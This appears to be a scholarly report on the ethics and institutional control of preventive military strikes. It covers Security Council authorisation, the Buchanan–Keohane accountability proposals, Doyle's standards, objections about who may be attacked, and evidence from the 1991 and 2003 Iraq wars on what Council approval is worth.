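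Suppose a strike today costs *S*, a strike next year costs *L*, and by next year the government will know for certain whether the adversary means to attack. If the government waits, it will have to strike only if the adversary does mean to attack, which has probability *p*, so the expected cost of waiting is *pL*. Striking today is better only if *S* is less than *pL*, which means the later strike must cost more than 1/*p* times as much as the earlier one. That is more than twice as much if the chance of attack is 50%, and more than twenty times as much if it is 5%.

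Intelligence never provides certainty, and a government has less reason to wait when it expects to learn little by waiting. The case for an early strike is therefore strongest when a programme will soon be out of reach of a strike and another year would reveal little about it. In 1981 Israel told the Security Council that Osirak had been about to move out of reach, because nobody could have bombed the reactor safely once it was running.

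By the same reasoning, a council that represented all the affected states could in principle correct two errors. A state acting alone will strike too often if it ignores foreigners' losses, and may strike too rarely if it bears the whole burden of protecting everyone. To correct these errors, the council's members would have to vote on the evidence and share the burden, and supporters of unilateral action expect the Security Council to do neither.

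Several writers stress that waiting can be dangerous. Delahunty, in *The "Bush Doctrine"*, cites Winston Churchill, who wrote in his memoirs that leaders deserve no credit for delaying a war when their country's safety is at stake. A 2005 essay in The American Interest adds that a state may use a nuclear weapon for blackmail, or as cover for aggression against its neighbours, without firing it. Posner's calculation leaves out that harm. The strategist Colin Gray, in a study for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, argued that the United States should keep preventive war as an option but choose it only very occasionally. These arguments show that some preventive strikes may be justified, but not that an individual government can identify which ones.

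### A paralysed Council and the duty to prevent

The High-level Panel of 2004 told states to bring good evidence to the Council, but *The American Interest* essay argues that this may not be enough. By late 2005 the Council had been slow to act in the former Yugoslavia, had not acted during the genocide in Rwanda, and had declined to take up North Korea's violation of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The essay argues that neither agreed criteria nor a larger Council would help much, since members' interests would still differ. It also counts seventeen authorisations of force in the fifteen years after 1990, so the Council was not paralysed in general. The complaint is strongest for weapons programmes, against which the Council had approved no strikes.

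Doubting the Council's refusals is no reason to trust the threatened state's own estimate, and some of the Council's critics have looked for a different judge.

Lee Feinstein, a foreign-policy analyst, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, then dean of Princeton's school of public and international affairs, proposed the best-known version in *A Duty to Prevent* (2004). They argued that states have a collective duty to stop governments "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction, even if that meant violating sovereignty. They modelled this duty on the idea that outsiders have a responsibility to protect people whose own government is massacring them. They called for early action, with measures short of war where possible, because some regimes had come close to a weapon without clearly breaking the treaties.

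Feinstein and Slaughter argue that the Security Council should decide first whether to use force. If it is deadlocked, the decision should go to the regional organisation most exposed to the danger, and then to another broad organisation such as NATO. They would let a state act alone or with a few willing partners only as a last resort, after trying these bodies in good faith. The Bush administration, by contrast, had claimed unilateral force as a right.

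Regional bodies have a clear advantage as judges because, as *The American Interest* essay points out, their members are likely both to bear the costs of a strike and to gain from it. The essay adds that when most neighbours of a programme agree that it is dangerous, their fear is probably based on correct facts. But a dominant member can control such a body. The essay's example is the group of eastern Caribbean states that endorsed the American invasion of Grenada in 1983. Some regions, such as East Asia, may have no suitable organisation.

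The essay therefore adds a coalition of democracies as another option. It argues that a leader who cannot persuade other democracies should hesitate, and that a rival body might push the Council to act. But a government that expects the Council to refuse can also go straight to the forum most likely to agree, and if there are enough forums to choose from, approval is evidence only that the government picked a favourable one. Feinstein and Slaughter's requirement of good faith is meant to prevent this, but when every other body has refused, the state that wants to strike decides whether it has met the requirement.

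## The case for approval with penalties for being wrong

Feinstein and Slaughter leave the last resort to the attacker's own judgement, but Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane wanted outsiders to judge the attacker, and wanted it to face a penalty if its strike proved wrong. *The Preventive Use of Force* accepts that preventive force is sometimes right, because people can also die if governments wait. But it would permit such force only within institutions that hold governments to what they said beforehand. It takes into account the basic rights of everyone affected, including people in the target state.

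*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018) sets out the complaint that, under the present rules, a veto can block a warranted strike. If the Council does approve a strike, the rules do little to hold the government that asked for it, or the members that voted for it, accountable for the result.

### The 2004 proposal

A state would have to sign a contract with a diverse group of other states before it could obtain authorisation to use preventive force. It would agree, before anyone knew how the strike would turn out, that outsiders would judge the strike and that it would face a penalty if they judged against it.

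The state would then put its evidence to the Security Council. The state would have to meet the usual tests of a just war and also show that somebody was planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2011) later applied the same provisions to humanitarian intervention and described the hearing in more detail. Governments would discuss every option, including non-military ones, and those that doubted the need for force could question those that supported it.

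Having to justify a strike publicly may restrain the state proposing it. Buchanan and Keohane point to the World Trade Organization, where governments hesitate to defend their own practices with arguments that others could later use against them. A government arguing for a strike on a half-built reactor would likewise have to consider which rivals might use the same argument.

After the strike, an impartial body would examine what the attacker had done and claimed. In the 2011 version, attackers must promise this body free access to the territory. It would report on the strike's actual effects and on whether the attacker's earlier account of the danger had been credible. Article 51 of the UN Charter, by contrast, leaves the reporting to the state that used force.

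The reviewers' findings would determine who faced sanctions. If they judged the strike unjustified, the attacker would pay compensation. If it was occupying the target state, it would still have to maintain order and supply food and medical care, but would lose much of its freedom to make decisions there. If the reviewers judged the strike justified, the states that had opposed it would face sanctions. According to Banta, states that had not shared the burden might have to pay for reconstruction or take responsibility for enforcing the peace. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to carry arms but are expected to accept equal burdens and risks, for example as medics.

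If the Council blocked the strike, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would hold its own hearing and review. This route reduces the power of a veto. A permanent member that expects the coalition to approve a strike anyway has a reason to bargain over the strike's terms in the Council.

A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest in their notes that the state could place assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them until the review was over. They cite the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran, which used such an arrangement.

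The other safeguard is meant to stop an attacker with a permanent seat from vetoing the review of its own strike. The lawyer Thomas Franck had pointed out, in connection with Iraq, that the veto does not apply to procedural matters, which any nine members can decide. The Council could therefore agree before the strike to treat votes on the reviewers' appointment, their report and any penalties as procedural. That agreement would need the permanent members' consent, because the powers that sponsored the Charter declared in 1945 that they could veto a decision on whether a matter was procedural. An attacker might consent in order to get its strike approved. Rival permanent members would have to consent too, although the same rule would expose them to penalties for opposing the strike.

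### What a penalty does to the decision to strike

An example with illustrative numbers, which are not from Buchanan and Keohane, shows the incentive to strike. Suppose the attacker gains 100 from a strike if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, and loses 20 in carrying it out either way. As in Richard Posner's example, the attacker ignores other people's losses. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the strike is worth 100*p* − 20 to the attacker on average, so it strikes whenever *p* is above 20%.

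With an added penalty of 60 for striking when there was no danger, the strike is worth 100*p* − 20 − 60(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. If the state expects to bear only a quarter of the penalty, the last term shrinks to 15(1 − *p*) and the threshold falls to about 30%. The table also shows a state that fears a much larger catastrophe and values the strike at 1,000.

| Share of the penalty the state expects to pay | Threshold if the strike is worth 100 | Threshold if the strike is worth 1,000 |
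|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% |
| A quarter | 30% | 3% |
| Half | 38% | 5% |
| All | 50% | 8% |

A fixed penalty therefore deters states least when the harm they fear is greatest. To raise the second state's threshold to 50%, the penalty would have to be 960. A fine that would stop a government from bombing a suspicious pesticide factory will hardly deter one that believes it is saving its people from destruction.

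Penalties may also help the Council tell strong cases from weak ones. If the penalty for being wrong is 60, a government that is 90% sure of the danger expects to lose 6, whereas one that is 30% sure expects to lose 42. Buchanan and Keohane cite the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones distrust every seller. A government with secret intelligence is in a similar position to the seller of a good car, and it can make its claim more believable by staking money on it.

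The illustration assumes that reviewers can find out whether the danger was real. They could search a bombed laboratory for weapons, but they could not observe whether its owners would have used them, so the penalty would probably depend on what the programme was making. An attacker that destroyed a real weapons programme might face no penalty, even if the target state had wanted the weapons only to deter its neighbours.

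Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as being wrong. If the attacker pays a fine for every mistaken strike, a government that reasonably relied on good intelligence pays as much as one that acted on a hunch. If it pays only for unreasonable strikes, it has less to fear from error, and reviewers must judge its reasoning from files it controls. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, doubts that a state considering war would share everything it knew, and expects its incentives to push it towards the wrong answer. Fines might change those incentives, but they would also give an attacker another reason to hide its files.

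### Doyle's four standards

Michael Doyle, a political scientist who had worked for Kofi Annan at the UN, proposed a scheme with reviews but no fines. He presented his book *Striking First* at the Carnegie Council in New York in 2008. Doyle thought the Caroline test was too strict, and could find only one case that came close to meeting it, a Dutch action against Japan in December 1941. He thought the Bush doctrine was much too loose, because it let each state act on whatever threat it perceived. He thought the Security Council had the right powers but no standards for using them.

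He proposed four standards, which both governments and Council members could apply:

- Lethality is the likely loss of life if nobody removes the threat.
- Likelihood is the probability that the threat will materialise, judged from the adversary's announced threats and past aggression as well as its power, ideology and type of government.
- Legitimacy covers the traditional just-war tests, including whether the response is proportionate, necessary and properly deliberated.
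- Legality concerns whether the adversary has broken the law and whether the response stays as close to the law as possible.

Banta notes that Doyle calls the standards "multiplicative", so a high score on one can make up for a lower score on another. Multiplying lethality by likelihood gives the expected harm. When the feared harm is very large, this calculation has the same defect as Yoo's rule, so the restraint has to come from the other two standards. Doyle thinks it did in the Cuban missile crisis, where he considers the American blockade justified but would have rejected an invasion.

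Doyle illustrates the procedure with a terrorist group that has attacked American embassies, has announced it will attack again, and is acquiring a nuclear weapon in a country that refuses to arrest its members. The president takes the evidence to Congress and then to the Security Council. If a permanent member vetoes a resolution that it should have supported, the president returns to Congress for a declaration of war, tries diplomacy once more, and then orders a strike designed to spare civilians. Afterwards, the president appoints a national commission to investigate the decision, and the Council appoints an international one.

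The only penalty Doyle proposes is a critical report. He hopes the prospect of one will make leaders behave more responsibly, and for some it may. But the president chooses the members of the national commission, and the United States could veto the international commission unless the Security Council had agreed to treat the vote as procedural.

Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, shared the platform with Doyle and supported everything except permission to strike after a veto. He preferred a flat ban, and predicted that the exception would "swallow the rule". A driver may run a red light to save a bus full of children and plead necessity in court, but the law does not license drivers in advance to run red lights when they judge it best. Koh had met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il in 2000, and observed that a clever lawyer could have used what Kim said to satisfy all four of Doyle's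 standards, though Koh thought an attack on Kim would have been a mistake.

Doyle answered that he wanted presidents to argue their case before acting, whereas Koh's rule would let them decide alone and explain later. The two men are closer than this exchange suggests, since a plea of necessity also needs someone to hear it. They disagree about whether published standards make a government think harder or merely tell its lawyers what to argue. Koh's example of Kim is a good reason to fear the second, at least where the government faces no penalty for a false claim.

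Koh also argued that the order in which a government seeks approval matters. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the American government went to the Security Council first, and Congress then voted to enforce the Council's resolution. Before the 2003 war, it went to Congress first, and once it had permission to use force it had no reason to bargain with France. If Koh is right, a contract with penalties would have to be agreed before a vote at home, while the government still needs something from other states.

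### Agreements to intervene made in advance

By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had come to doubt the coalition of democracies. Democratic governments might use it to pursue their own interests, and since they answer only to their own voters, they might give too little weight to harm done to foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane thought hearings and reviews could reduce that danger. But these would not make Russia and China accept a body that bypassed their vetoes and that they would probably regard as a hostile alliance. The two men feared that a coalition would provoke rival alliances and damage co-operation on trade and the climate. One of them had attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where Chinese participants attacked a similar American plan at length.

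They proposed precommitment regimes instead. A democratic government would sign a contract allowing states of its choosing to intervene on its territory if, for example, rebels or soldiers overthrew it. The intervening states would not need the Council's approval, so no permanent member could veto the intervention. But any nine Council members could cancel the contract by a procedural vote. The government could withdraw at any time, though people who had seized power illegally could not. The intervening states would still have to accept hearings beforehand and a review afterwards.

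The 2011 regimes protect fragile democracies and stop atrocities. They do not cover weapons programmes, and it is hard to see how they could, because they depend on the consent of the state where force is used. A government hiding a weapons programme will not agree to have it bombed. A state could conceivably consent in advance to the destruction of any secret enrichment plant in return for nuclear fuel, but Buchanan and Keohane do not propose that.

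### Whether a state that has not attacked is a fair target

Prior consent would also remove a moral difficulty that the philosopher Steven Lee raised about the 2004 proposal in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). Lee argues that to justify preventive force, one must show how a state can be morally liable to attack, meaning that it has lost its right not to be attacked, when its aggression is only expected. He thinks Buchanan and Keohane fail to show this. If he is right, a careful hearing and an honest review would make it more certain that the attacker had predicted the state's actions correctly, but would not show that the state was liable to attack.

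In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee argues that a state becomes liable when it begins an attack, even if it has not yet done any harm, but not when it only intends to attack. He compares this to the law on conspiracies and attempts, which punishes people before they have hurt anyone, but only once they have acted on their intention. In his view, permission from an international body would not change this standard, though he grants that requiring permission might reduce the number of wars that a permissive rule would cause. He still expects a flat ban to work better, because states would be biased in applying the exceptions.

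Buchanan and Keohane replied to Lee's critique in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), maintaining that an appropriate institutional process could justify preventive force. Banta quotes their claim that such institutions could "help ensure" that a war stays proportionate despite the risks of toppling a government. But Lee's objection is about whom an attacker may harm, and proportionality only limits the amount of harm.

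Buchanan addressed liability in a 2007 essay, which Banta also discusses, arguing that preventive force can be a form of self-defence against people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on others. On this view, planning a massacre is already a wrong because it exposes the intended victims to a danger they should not have to bear. This reasonably extends the law of conspiracy, which the 2004 article also cites. The two sides still disagree about how much preparation is enough.

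Even clear preparation by a government may not make its soldiers liable to attack. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, agrees with most of Doyle's proposals but thinks Doyle largely overlooks this problem. He imagines leaders who are secretly planning an aggressive war for next year while their soldiers train at their bases, unaware of the plan. The leaders may be liable to attack, but the soldiers have done nothing wrong. Killing them looks like killing a Swedish soldier in his barracks today, which would be murder.

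These soldiers are not liable merely because they will attack later, since in a long war against a state with universal conscription the same could be true of its schoolchildren. McMahan suggests that the soldiers may be liable because they chose to enlist, and so committed themselves to obey, and had the bad luck to serve leaders who were planning aggression. He admits that this solution is incomplete and less satisfactory than one would like.

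A strike on a technology programme mostly endangers technicians, guards and people who live nearby. McMahan's argument from enlistment might apply to the guards, but it does not apply to the neighbours, and it applies to the technicians only if they share responsibility for what their leaders intend. Lister criticises Buchanan for giving civilian deaths almost no attention, although an attacker can usually be more certain that a strike will kill civilians than that it is necessary.

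Lee's objection does not defeat the proposal in every case. It is weakest when the target state has threatened its neighbours and broken a treaty to build a weapon, since that state has already done something wrong. It is strongest when the target state is doing lawful research that others fear, because the attacker would then need evidence that the state plans to use the results, and governments are least likely to have that kind of evidence.

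### Banta's second Iraq war

Benjamin Banta, a political scientist, grants for the sake of argument that preventive war can be self-defence and asks what happens after it. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under the rules that Buchanan, Keohane and Doyle propose. In his version, outsiders have widely confirmed that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction and ties to terrorists. The Council still does not approve the invasion, but much of the world accepts the United States and its partners as a legitimate coalition of democracies. Before invading, the Bush administration promises to submit to an impartial review.

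Banta then argues that the occupation would have gone much as it did. The reviewers would have found the claims about weapons true, so the United States would have kept control of the country. Research on occupations suggests that keeping order takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had roughly 25 million people, so the occupiers needed about 500,000 soldiers. The United States never had even 200,000 there. If it had announced a force that large beforehand, Iraqis and others would have suspected a war of conquest.

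The rules would not have prevented particular mistakes either. American officials dismissed thousands of ruling party members from their jobs and disbanded an army of some 400,000, which gave many of those men reason to join the insurgency. Banta cites an estimate of half a million Iraqi deaths, most of them caused by the aftermath of the invasion. He concludes that the war would have been disproportionate even if the judgement about the weapons had been correct.

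Banta also compares this war with doing nothing. In his worst case, terrorists eventually use Iraqi weapons to kill large numbers of Americans, and the United States then fights a defensive war against a somewhat stronger Iraq. He thinks fewer people would probably have died even then than in this war. That comparison is guesswork, since the toll would depend on which weapon the terrorists used and where.

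His main point is stronger, and it reveals a gap in the penalty. A fine for a false claim about weapons gives a government a reason to check its intelligence, but no reason to plan for the occupation. Buchanan and Keohane want reviewers to consider whether the attacker acted proportionately, so the reviewers could count deaths in the aftermath. But the worst of the violence in Iraq came after February 2006, nearly three years into the war, so money in escrow would have to stay there at least that long.

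Banta chose a war to replace a government because he regards it as the hardest test. An air raid on a single building involves no occupation, so much of his argument does not apply. But an attacker can promise a raid and end up in a war, so a contract would have to specify what the attacker would owe if the fighting spread.

### Who would pay, vote honestly and sign

Escrow would solve the collection problem if states agreed to it. The 1981 precedent offers limited encouragement, because the United States had already frozen Iran's money and Iran agreed to an arrangement that released part of it. Nobody holds the assets of the United States, China or Russia in the same way, so a great power would have to hand over its own money voluntarily before a strike it believed necessary. Some critics quoted by Banta conclude that only something close to a world government could enforce the scheme.

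Penalties for opposing strikes could also lead Council members to approve ones that are probably unjustified. Suppose a member with no stake in the dispute thinks there is only a 10% chance that the danger is real, and faces a penalty of 30 if it opposes a strike that reviewers later find justified. Its expected penalty for opposing the strike is 3. If only the states that do the fighting bear the consequences of a mistaken strike, the member loses nothing by approving. It therefore approves a strike that it believes is nine times as likely to hit a harmless programme as a dangerous one.

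The remedy is to penalise members for wrong approvals as well. If a wrong approval also carries a penalty of 30, approving this strike brings the member an average penalty of 27, so it votes against. With equal penalties, a member approves only when the danger is more likely than not. Raising that threshold to 75% would require the penalty for a wrong approval to be three times the penalty for a wrong refusal. But a member could still avoid both penalties by abstaining, and since a resolution needs nine votes in favour, enough abstentions would defeat it. To work, the contract would have to treat an abstention as a vote against.

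The penalties also apply unevenly, because reviewers examine a strike only after it has happened. If a permanent member's veto holds, there is no strike to review and the member faces no penalty, even if the danger was real. It risks a penalty only if the coalition of democracies approves the strike and somebody carries it out. The pressure to approve would therefore fall mainly on members whose votes could not stop the strike. The penalty on vetoes also depends on the coalition, the part of the scheme that Buchanan and Keohane later came to doubt.

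Buchanan thinks states would sign anyway. According to Banta, Buchanan argues that governments able to use preventive force need credibility and allies, while weaker states want a way to restrain the strong. Henry Shue is somewhat sympathetic and thinks the scheme could reduce the fear of surprise attack that drives rivals to strike first. David Luban agrees with its general direction but objects that the institutions it needs do not exist and may not for the foreseeable future. Buchanan has suggested excluding states with recent records of serious human rights violations, but Lister replies that this would exclude nearly every likely user, including the United States.

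In the earlier illustration, a government that is 30% sure of the danger gains 10 on average by striking outside the scheme. If it signs, it expects to lose 42 in penalties, so it will sign only if approval is worth more than that. A government that is 90% sure will sign if approval is worth more than 6. The scheme would therefore attract the governments with the best evidence but fail to attract many of those it most needs to restrain.

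Abraham Sofaer, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, suggested a way to narrow that gap in a paper for Istituto Affari Internazionali's *The United Nations and the New Threats* (2004). He wanted the Council to evaluate every use of force, approved or not, and to attach "some accountability for its consequences". A state could not escape review by refusing to sign. But a state that refused would have put no money in escrow, and if it held a permanent seat it could veto any sanctions. Staying outside would leave it worse off only if striking without approval carried a separate penalty.

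## Whether refusal of approval costs a powerful state anything

The Security Council has no army of its own to stop a state from using force without its approval, and no institution fines a state that does so. A refusal can therefore restrain a powerful state only if others act on it. Foreign governments can withhold bases, money and diplomatic support, and voters can turn against the leader who ordered the strike. Scholars disagree about whether governments and voters do this often enough to restrain powerful states, and about why the Council's vote should influence them.

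### How a body without an army could restrain a strong state

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by who has power, expect a refusal to cost a strong state very little, and expect the state to obey only when it did not much want to strike. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1995) that institutions reflect the interests of the strongest states and have hardly any independent influence on what states do. The lawyer Michael Glennon similarly argued in *Why the Security Council Failed* (2003), published soon after the invasion of Iraq, that states had broken the Charter's rules on force too often for the rules to bind anyone, and that American dominance and other powers' efforts to check it had made the Council unworkable.

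If refusal does a powerful state no harm, it is hard to explain why such states seek approval at all. *Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson 2006) notes that from 1990 the United States obtained endorsements from the Security Council, NATO or both for virtually every intervention, and that it tried hard but failed to win the Council's approval over Kosovo and Iraq. Governments also often pursue all fifteen Council votes when nine would do, and make concessions to win the extra ones. A realist can reply that a state loses little by asking, and that the United States went to war in both Kosovo and Iraq without the approval it had sought.

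Another account relies on legitimacy, the belief that an institution has a right to be obeyed. Ian Hurd, who developed this account in *After Anarchy* (2007), argues that the Council has power because states regard it as legitimate, and that they compete to associate their policies with it. A state that defies the Council loses that association. If Hurd is right, a refusal should harm the state even when it reveals nothing new about the proposed strike, and should harm it less if people come to think the Council unfair.

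In a 2001 article, Erik Voeten modelled a superpower that can act outside the Security Council, alone or with allies. Other members may accept a resolution they dislike because they would rather influence the operation than be left out of it, while the superpower may make concessions because it values approval. The better its prospects of acting outside the Council, the less it has to concede. In a 2005 article on why the Council's approval can make force seem legitimate, Voeten added a reason why acting without approval might harm a superpower. A single government that punishes a superpower for going too far achieves little and risks retaliation, so each waits for the others. If they all treat the Council's vote as marking the limit, they know when to resist together. This can work even if the Council is unfair or poorly informed, as long as governments expect one another to respond to its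 votes.

In Thompson's own account, approval provides information that two groups of outsiders need. Foreign governments can usually judge the target for themselves, but they do not know how far the attacker's ambitions extend. An attacker that goes to the Council accepts constraints and burdens: it has less freedom of action, has to bargain, acts later, and faces closer scrutiny afterwards. A state with designs on the whole region would be less willing to accept these, so going to the Council reassures other governments. Foreign publics know much less about the dispute and have little reason to study it. Approval from fifteen governments with different interests quickly signals to them that the action serves somebody besides the attacker.

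Other versions of the information account concern the attacker's own voters. Fang (2008), in *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics*, asks why President Bush sought a resolution on Iraq when the Council might well refuse it. In Fang's model, a leader with a private agenda can be forced to behave like one who cares only about the outcome, because he wants to win elections. Chapman, in *Securing Approval*, argues that voters can take a refusal as a warning that an action will be very costly or is too aggressive.

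The accounts disagree most about a veto by a rival that would have voted no whatever the evidence. If Hurd is right, the veto still hurts the state seeking approval, at least among people who respect the Council's procedures. It can also hurt on Voeten's account, because governments need only a common signal to coordinate. If votes matter because of the information they convey, outsiders should largely ignore the veto.

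### What outsiders can learn from a vote

An example with numbers invented for this report shows why. Suppose an outsider thinks a proposed strike is as likely as not to be justified, meaning warranted by the evidence available at the time. Imagine 200 requests for approval, half of them justified.

A friendly state approves 95 of the 100 justified strikes and 80 of the 100 unjustified ones, so its approval raises the chance that a strike is justified only from 50% to 54% (95 of 175). A sceptical state approves 60 justified strikes and 10 unjustified ones, so its approval raises the chance to 86% (60 of 70). The table also includes a rival state that approves almost no strikes.

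| Council member | Approves if justified | Approves if unjustified | Chance the strike is justified after it approves | Chance after it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Determined rival | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

The order is reversed for refusals. The friend's refusal does the most damage, lowering the chance to 20%. The sceptic's lowers it to 31%, and the determined rival's barely lowers it, to 48%. A powerful state should therefore worry more about losing its allies' votes than about an enemy's veto.

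Outsiders can also combine the votes to judge whether the strike is justified. If the members judge separately, and the sceptic approves but the rival vetoes, the chance that it is justified is about 85%, almost as high as if the rival had not voted. If the friend and the sceptic both refuse, the chance is 10%. The draft resolution may fail in either case, leaving the attacker in the same legal position, but a foreign government deciding whether to lend its airfields would have good reason to treat them differently. After a veto, the attacker may still be able to show its partners that a large majority supported the strike, which it cannot do if it failed to win nine votes.

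This arithmetic assumes that members vote on the evidence, however strictly or leniently. A sceptic that sells its vote counts as a friend in the calculation, and outsiders who know about the sale learn little from its approval. Thompson reports that James Baker, the American secretary of state, spent much of November 1990 offering concessions and side-payments to Council members. Thompson counts this as one of the costs that made the American request credible to other governments. It is reasonable to treat those costs as evidence of American restraint, but bought votes are weaker evidence that the policy was right.

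Whether a government asks for approval is also informative. A government may bypass the Council because it expects to lose, and outsiders can infer this without seeing a vote. In 2007, Terrence Chapman published a model of a leader's choice between acting alone and consulting an institution. Fey, Jo and Kenkel (2012), in *Information and International Institutions Revisited*, showed that his solution to the model was wrong, partly because the voters in it did not learn properly from the leader's choice.

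In the corrected model, Fey and colleagues found several possible outcomes. Voters who want a change of policy may support a leader who always acts alone. Voters who prefer the status quo may oppose every proposal, whatever the institution's position, because the institution approves only policies that the leader would carry out against their wishes anyway. Fey and colleagues do not claim that these are the only outcomes, but they show that an institution's vote may have no effect even on voters who reason correctly, so establishing that it does have an effect requires evidence, not just a model.

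### What the United States paid for approval in 1990

Thompson's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1990–91, chosen because a superpower facing a much weaker enemy had the least need of an institution. American forces did most of the fighting, and the coalition was a significant burden in military terms. The United States still sought the Council's support at every stage after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council passed twelve resolutions by the end of November.

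The United States had to delay and compromise to keep this support. On 6 August the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq, and American and British warships were ready to enforce it at once. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted to stop the ships that were breaking it. Baker persuaded President Bush to wait, because acting without a further resolution might lose the Soviet Union's support. The Council did not permit the navies to use force until 25 August, and China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on tighter wording than the Americans wanted.

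The delay over the war itself was longer. Thatcher warned Bush against going back to the UN Security Council for permission to attack, since "we risk amendments". The Soviet Union wanted to give Iraq until 31 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, and the Council's members settled on a French compromise of 15 January. American planners had not wanted to announce any date. The military needed part of the wait to move troops, but the wait lasted weeks longer than that, and Bush feared that more people would die because the Iraqi army had time to dig in.

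Washington also limited its aims. Toppling Saddam Hussein was among the early options, and prewar polls showed that many Americans wanted it, but the resolutions covered only the liberation of Kuwait. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions authorised. He had other reasons to stop, including the burden of an occupation and fear of a power vacuum, so the resolutions were probably one restraint among several.

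In return, the United States got help from governments that had been reluctant. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an attack. President Mitterrand of France thought self-defence under Article 51 was a sufficient legal basis, but told Baker that "fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers" and that he needed a resolution. Almost forty countries eventually sent military or medical personnel.

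This is good evidence that approval was valuable to the United States, but weaker evidence about the effect of refusal, because the Council did not refuse. Governments may also have exaggerated their need for a resolution to gain influence over the war. Iraq had already invaded and annexed Kuwait, so the case for force was much easier to make than it would be against a half-built laboratory.

Thompson also uses the war to test the information explanation against the legitimacy explanation. In 325 pages of speeches from four Council debates, he found only one speech in which a delegate approvingly called the Council or its resolutions legitimate. Delegates referred constantly to the "will" or "voice" of the international community, which fits the idea that the Council's diversity impressed people. In France, 75% of people approved of using force in October 1990, but only 42% approved of French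 participation in early November. Thompson argues that people who thought the war legitimate should have felt more obliged to join it.

Neither test is very strong. Diplomats on the Council have little reason to defend its right to decide, and "the will of the international community" is close to a claim of legitimacy. Someone can also believe a war is right and still not want a son to fight in it. Thompson accepts that publics probably respond to both norms and information.

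### Who paid in 1991 and 2003

Money is the plainest measure of what approval is worth. In a note to *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane observe that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 war, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the 2003 war, which the Council had not approved. If the two wars had cost the same, the United States would have paid about four times as much for the second.

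Not all of that difference can be due to the Council. According to the figures Thompson collected, other states gave the United States about $54 billion for the 1991 war.

| Contributor | Payment to the United States, 1990–91 |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $16.8 billion |
| Kuwait | $16.1 billion |
| Japan | $10.0 billion |
| Germany | $6.5 billion |
| United Arab Emirates | $4.1 billion |
| South Korea | $0.3 billion |

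More than two-thirds of this came from Kuwait, which Iraq had occupied, and two of its neighbours in the Gulf. All three had strong reasons to pay for the war even without a resolution. The Council's effect is easier to see in the $16.5 billion from Japan and Germany. Their constitutions and public opinion made it difficult to support a war, and their governments justified the payments by pointing to the UN. In 2003 there was no occupied oil state to pay, so the United States would have borne some of the burden even if the Council had approved.

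An attacker that is refused approval can also lose military help from other states. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a resolution in 2003 would have given the government "something to work with domestically", and was confident that it would have changed public opinion enough to allow more active support, such as a base for American ground troops. This is one official's opinion, given after the event.

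Single air strikes also harm the state that launches them, though the harm is harder to measure. After the United States bombed a chemical plant in Sudan on its own in 1998, an American policymaker told Thompson that the attack had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". A government that was sure a plant was making nerve gas would probably accept a few months of strained relations to destroy it.

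### What approval does to public opinion

About 70% of western Europeans supported intervention in the Gulf in 1990, whereas 19% of Europeans in a January 2003 poll supported the coming war in Iraq. Much had changed besides the Council's position, so comparing answers to different questions about the 2003 war is more useful. Slovakia was the only one of thirty European countries where more people agreed than disagreed that the United States should intervene without UN approval. When pollsters asked whether the respondent's own country should take part with the Council's approval, supporters outnumbered opponents in fifteen countries. A Gallup International poll in January 2003 found that the prospect of UN authorisation raised support by 30% to 50% in most European Union countries and by 56% in Australia.

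American presidents also seem to gain from Security Council approval. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, studied changes in presidents' approval ratings during all militarised disputes between 1945 and 2001. After controlling for other influences, they found that when the Council supported a proposed use of force, the president's rating rose by as much as nine points more than it otherwise would have. They found no such effect from regional organisations or other UN actions.

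Nine points is the top of their range, and the Council did not choose at random which operations to support, so it may have approved the ones that Americans would have liked anyway. But that is a weaker explanation for the finding in Chapman (2009), *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, that between 1946 and 2001 the gain was larger when the veto-holding members' foreign policy preferences were further from those of the United States. The illustration of the friend and the sceptic predicts this pattern, while simple respect for the Council as an institution does not obviously predict it.

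Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly choose which respondents read that an organisation has approved an operation. In *Validating Threat*, Recchia and Chu (2021) ran experiments in three countries about joining a military coalition against terrorists. Approval consistently raised support, although earlier writers had expected it to add little because the public already favours force against an aggressive threat. The effect may arise because people doubt that leaders are sincere about the threat, a doubt that preventive strikes also raise. Approval from the African Union had about as much effect as approval from the UN.

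*Social Cues* (Chu 2025) poses a more serious problem for the information account. It covers humanitarian wars and draws on nine surveys and survey experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt. NATO's endorsement raised American support for an intervention even when the Council had already approved it, but the Council's approval added little once people knew of NATO's. On the information account, NATO's approval should hardly change anyone's mind, because its members are mostly American allies and so correspond to the friend in the illustration.

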